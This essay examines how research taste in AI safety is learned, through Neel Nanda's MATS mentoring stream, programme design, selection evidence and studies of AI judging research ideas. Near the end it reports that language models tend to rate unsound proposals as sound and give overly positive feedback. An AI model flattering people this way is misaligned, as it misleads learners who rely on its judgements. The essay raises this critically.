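People also can't learn from as many examples. A researcher who tested three ideas a year would need 2,000 years to see 6,000 outcomes, so people depend more on good explanations. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* describes nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. They then built a training programme around those signs, which spread widely, though that doesn't prove it improved anyone's judgement.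 The interviews do show that experts can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words when asked about specific cases. Olah's and Nanda's discussions of individual ratings are closer to these interviews than to a lecture on good taste.

A pupil who learns from a mentor's examples might overtake the mentor. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* describes an older experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests, and a psychologist built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rules consistently. A pupil who worked out a mentor's usual rule and ignored the mentor's occasional lapses could gain in the same way, but would still inherit any bias in the rule.

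The rule can also go out of date. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7 per cent on recent articles, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 per cent. The first model had learned lower standards from the older examples and put about 50 per cent too many pitches in the top tier. Management research probably changes more slowly than interpretability, so an interpretability mentor's rule may go out of date even faster.

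### What talent might explain

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* says that "Talent surely matters", even when people have good conditions for learning. Not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. Players such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, though the others could recognise that a move was right when someone led them through it.

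It is hard to judge whether a mentor's teaching has worked, because a pupil may follow the mentor's explanation of an excellent idea, agree with it and repeat it accurately, yet never produce an idea like it. The rating exercise would then improve the pupil's judgement of other people's ideas, but the pupil would still depend on others for the best ones.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, on the same 6,000 pairs, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent. They suspect that GPT-4.1 learned more because it reasoned better and knew more recent research. The analogy to students is loose, but two students with the same mentor and practice could differ for either reason. Only better reasoning looks much like talent, since a student can catch up on reading.

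One of Gong and colleagues' 48 senior judges placed all eight pitches correctly, which hints at unusual ability. If the judges had all been equally good, with the group's average accuracy, the chance of anyone getting a perfect score would have been only about 1 in 70. The judge may have had exceptional taste, or may have recognised some of the articles. A second test with unfamiliar pitches would help to show which, but even another perfect score wouldn't show whether the judge had the ability from the start or learned it from a mentor or from years of reading submissions.

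## What this implies for training programmes

Nanda thinks supervisors can help because taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use. A pupil might spend three weeks on an experiment that a mentor could have ruled out in a sentence. He sees his main job as lending pupils his taste while they develop their own. He helps them choose a problem, tells them when to abandon a dead end, suggests other explanations for their results and points out papers they have missed. The pupils do the day-to-day coding and experiments.

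Relying on a mentor's research taste can keep mentees from developing their own. Two people with 12 weeks to write a paper will usually finish fastest by doing what the mentor suggests, but they may learn little about why the suggestion was good. Nanda's advice to write down the answer you expect before asking the mentor would let mentees practise their own judgement each time. This requires no extra work from the mentor, but a programme that judges itself by its papers has little reason to insist on it.

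### Nanda's stream and what it costs

Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a full-time programme of several months that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS is divided into streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. For the stream he advertised in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. He offered about 32 of them a paid, five-week exploration phase online, with three part-time weeks of reading, talks and projects of a few days each, followed by a two-week sprint in pairs. The eight or so people with the best sprint projects would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers in pairs, and each pair would meet Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

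The next round again had about 32 places in the exploration phase and about eight in the research phase, which ran from June to August 2026 (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*).

Eight people make four pairs. Each pair has a 1.5-hour check-in every week for 12 weeks, which takes 18 hours of Nanda's time per pair, or 72 hours in total. If both people in a pair work 40 hours a week, they put in 960 hours between them, or about 53 hours of research for each hour of mentoring. Nanda also spends time on Slack messages, reading applications and running the exploration phase, which these figures leave out. Still, 18 hours leaves room for deliberate practice. The 40-minute rating exercise would use less than 4 per cent of a pair's time with him, though discussing the disagreements would add to that.

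### Selection or training?

By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven of his alumni were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute. The MATS page for his stream, *Neel Nanda*, now gives the number of scholars he has worked with as about 60.

The papers can't show how much taste Nanda's pupils gained, because his own taste also shaped the papers. Jobs are somewhat better evidence, since an employer hires the pupil without the mentor. But employers may want technique more than taste, and they may be relying on Nanda's recommendation. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from publications.

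Good taste, which Nanda hopes to teach, is also one of the things he looks for in an application. He picks his final eight after seeing what they produce in a two-week sprint. Some arrive having written several good interpretability papers. But in one 2025 cohort, five of the eight had little experience in the field, and some of those five had already done notable work halfway through the programme. So he isn't only picking experienced researchers, but he may be picking people who would have learned quickly anywhere.

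*Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data, apparently by its own staff, provides some evidence from outside Nanda's stream. It followed 23 of his trainees who were also in the general applicant pool for summer 2026. Thirteen of them (57 per cent) were ranked by at least one stream as people it would like to take, compared with 19 per cent of all the empirical research applicants who got as far as applying to streams. MATS had rejected 14 of the 23 on its central scores, but streams ranked eight of those anyway. Mentors may have noticed taste that the scores did not capture. However, these counts may include Nanda's own rankings, and he had already selected these people before he trained them.

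A fairer test would compare people who narrowly got into Nanda's research phase with people who narrowly missed it. If he ranked all 32 after the sprint, numbers 5 to 8 would probably differ very little from numbers 9 to 12, since he describes his assessments of applicants as very noisy. Two years later, judges who didn't know who had got in could read the papers both groups had written without him, and rate the choice of question separately from the execution. A large gap between the groups would be hard to explain by selection.

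But four people on each side are far too few. Even with ten cohorts, or 40 people a side, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, enough to move an average researcher to about the 73rd percentile. The people who narrowly miss also get a good deal of help. In the 2025 cohort, five people who went no further than the exploration phase found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. The test would therefore measure what 12 weeks with Nanda add to that help.

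MATS could run a larger version of this comparison. According to MATS (2026), the overview of the same unsigned analysis, the programme made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. When mentors can't separate two applicants, MATS could also choose between them by lottery, which would make the comparison even cleaner.

### More mentors, more time or better selection

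Nanda's stream selects people, gives them short projects to practise on and then provides a mentor, so we can't tell from its success which of these matters most. A programme with a limited budget has to guess, and each of the three explanations of taste implies a different way to spend the money.

If people learn taste mainly from mentors, a programme should recruit more mentors and keep groups small. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort up to then, and tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. At that minimum, if every meeting is one to one, each mentor spends about 14 hours in meetings over the 12 weeks. That isn't much, which suggests that willingness and skill are scarcer than time. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he finds supervising people really fun, whereas lots of researchers do it grudgingly. The people MATS interviewed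 still saw the shortage of senior supervisors as a major bottleneck, because each one can take on only so many juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Large courses without mentors would do better to teach technique, since Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, advises people without a mentor to work on other skills before taste.

If repetition matters most, spending 12 weeks on one paper is a poor way to learn to choose problems, because fellows make only one choice and the 12 weeks often end before anyone knows whether it was good. Six two-week sprints would give them six choices, with quicker but noisier feedback on each. The amount of choosing also varies between streams. In a cybersecurity stream in summer 2026, the mentors assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellows, who would practise tactical taste but not strategic taste.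 In a much larger stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. This gives fellows practice at choosing and takes little time, and they would learn more from it if they wrote down what they expected from the projects they turned down and later checked what became of them.

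Longer support would let more people see how their choices turned out. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for one. In August 2026, it also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year. The residency offers the longest support, but it is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, who have already had the most practice.

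If taste is mostly talent, programmes should spend their money on finding people who have it. MATS now gives applicants to its empirical track one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. In summer 2026 it tried out a taste test in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, another page of the unsigned analysis, reports that streams ranked 47 per cent of the applicants with the top grade and 12 per cent of those with the bottom grade. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 per cent of the time. The scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with MATS's main measure of research, technical and soft skills, so the test seems to measure something else.

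It is less clear whether that something is taste. Streams passed over most of the applicants who had scored well by misusing AI, which suggests that mentors knew the test results and may have partly based their rankings on them. A mentor's wish to work with someone is also very different from that person's ability to choose good problems.

MATS's coding test predicted who got in across three cohorts, but MATS found almost no relationship between the scores and mentors' later ratings of the fellows. This may be partly because weak coders rarely got in, so the fellows' scores varied little. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything measured at the application stage explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in those ratings in three successive cohorts. The ratings covered domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the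 mission, but not taste, so MATS has been testing applicants for taste without following it up. It could give a new version of the taste test to fellows on their last day and to people on the waiting list.

### What employers want

The employers MATS interviewed mostly want people who can quickly carry out experiments on an existing research agenda. But they expect that within two to five years AI will take over much of the junior technical work, and taste and strategic judgement will matter more. Most of the technical organisations expect people who can start entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. The study describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill to cultivate and the hardest to pin down.

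A programme that picks fast workers and has them rely on a mentor's taste suits the first kind of demand very well. It may leave its graduates badly placed for the second, since employers complained that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some employers suggested a standard report in which the mentor rates each fellow's taste and independence as well as their speed and communication. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research and leave even less time to learn.

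These forecasts are based on impressions from 23 interviews. A reader asked how accurate the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had been, and was told that nobody had formally checked.

### Second-generation mentors

The obvious way to get more mentors is to use former pupils, which Nanda encourages. He told 80,000 Hours that newcomers too often email the most prominent person in a field, who has the least time, and that someone who joined his team in the last six months can often mentor a beginner well. He suggests writing to a paper's first author, who is usually more junior, rather than the senior academic listed last.

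Arthur Conmy went through MATS with Nanda, worked for him at Google DeepMind, and now works at Anthropic and runs his own MATS stream. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda can't take, so someone who narrowly misses Nanda's stream may still get a mentor whom Nanda trained. Conmy meets his fellows as a group for an hour a week and arranges extra meetings fairly often. He looks above all for people who execute quickly, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach fast execution. That makes sense for a mentor who can supply the research taste himself. If most mentors chose this way, though, programmes would fill up with people who are good at technique but depend on their mentors for taste.

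Taste may also get weaker as people pass it on. In the earlier example, the pupil's imperfect copying lowered the correlation between scores and success from 0.5 to 0.4. If that pupil becomes a mentor and the next pupil copies them equally well, the correlation falls to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Real second-generation mentors also learn from their own projects, which could easily make up the loss. A shared bias is harder to correct. If Nanda's 60 or so scholars train several hundred people, much of the field could end up sharing a mistake in his taste.

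Nanda warns about mentors with poor taste, so having time to spare isn't enough to qualify someone as a mentor. Beginners can't easily tell a good mentor from a poor one. A programme with 100 mentors can do this better by asking each of them to predict how the projects in a cohort will turn out, then comparing the predictions with the results a year or two later. A single cohort would provide little evidence about any one mentor, but MATS now runs three a year.

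Fellows can also practise on each other. In the study by Baig and colleagues, when the analysis included only judgements researchers felt strongly about, estimated agreement on which proposal was better rose from 53 per cent before paired discussions to 68 per cent afterwards. Those researchers were experienced, so the result may not apply to fellows, and more agreement doesn't mean the judgements were more accurate. Still, Nanda's exploration phase has about 32 participants, and two of them can discuss proposals for an hour without taking any of his time.

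### Could AI supply the missing feedback?

A language model could score a pupil's 20 ideas in seconds, as often as the pupil liked. If the scores were accurate, programmes could train many more people with the mentors they have.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. The training data contained about 720,000 pairs, matched by field and date, and the models saw only titles and abstracts. The best one got 82.7 per cent of 1,000 test pairs right, up from 69.7 per cent before training. An answer counted only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. The trained model did just as well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6 per cent, so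 a pupil might get nearly the same help from an ordinary chatbot.

Citations are risky to learn from in a field with as many fads as interpretability, because a fashionable paper can collect a lot of them before people lose interest. Conversely, some important papers get few citations at first, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Abstracts also usually report how the work turned out, whereas a pupil needs a judgement on a one-line description of an idea nobody has tried.

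Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *IdeaTaste* whether AI comes up with the ideas that researchers go on to pursue. They gave AI agents the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, asked for proposals, and compared these with papers from January to August 2026. The proposals matched the papers about 18 per cent as closely as the papers matched one another. The match was much closer on the problem and the reasons for studying it than on the method.

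That figure is weak evidence about the best AI available now. Most of the six models were small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none was the flagship of a leading company. But a better model wouldn't necessarily score higher. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but got the worst ratings from expert reviewers. Matching what a field does next is also a doubtful measure of taste, since the whole field can be wrong.

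The reviewers' scores may matter more to a training programme. The reviewers, who did not know who had written what, scored the AI proposals only 4 points lower than the human papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success, on a scale of 0 to 100. A beginner who judges an idea partly by how well it reads could easily overrate the AI proposals.

The test by Baig and colleagues comes closest to what a mentor does. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tried, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and stronger models have come out since. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' post objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model did very little reasoning, so the results may understate the ability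 of both.

AI feedback may also be too positive. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. Nanda's remedy, described to 80,000 Hours, is to tell the model that a friend wrote the text and wants brutal honesty. He admits that the model may then find too many flaws, but he prefers that problem. Pupils who can't yet tell real flaws from invented ones might not share his preference.

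Neither Tong and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested whether a trainee learns anything from an AI's judgements. MATS could test this within one summer by giving a random half of its 120 fellows AI ratings of their ideas each week, then asking all the fellows to judge a set of finished but unpublished projects without help. Fellows who had relied on the ratings instead of questioning them might well do worse than those who never had them.
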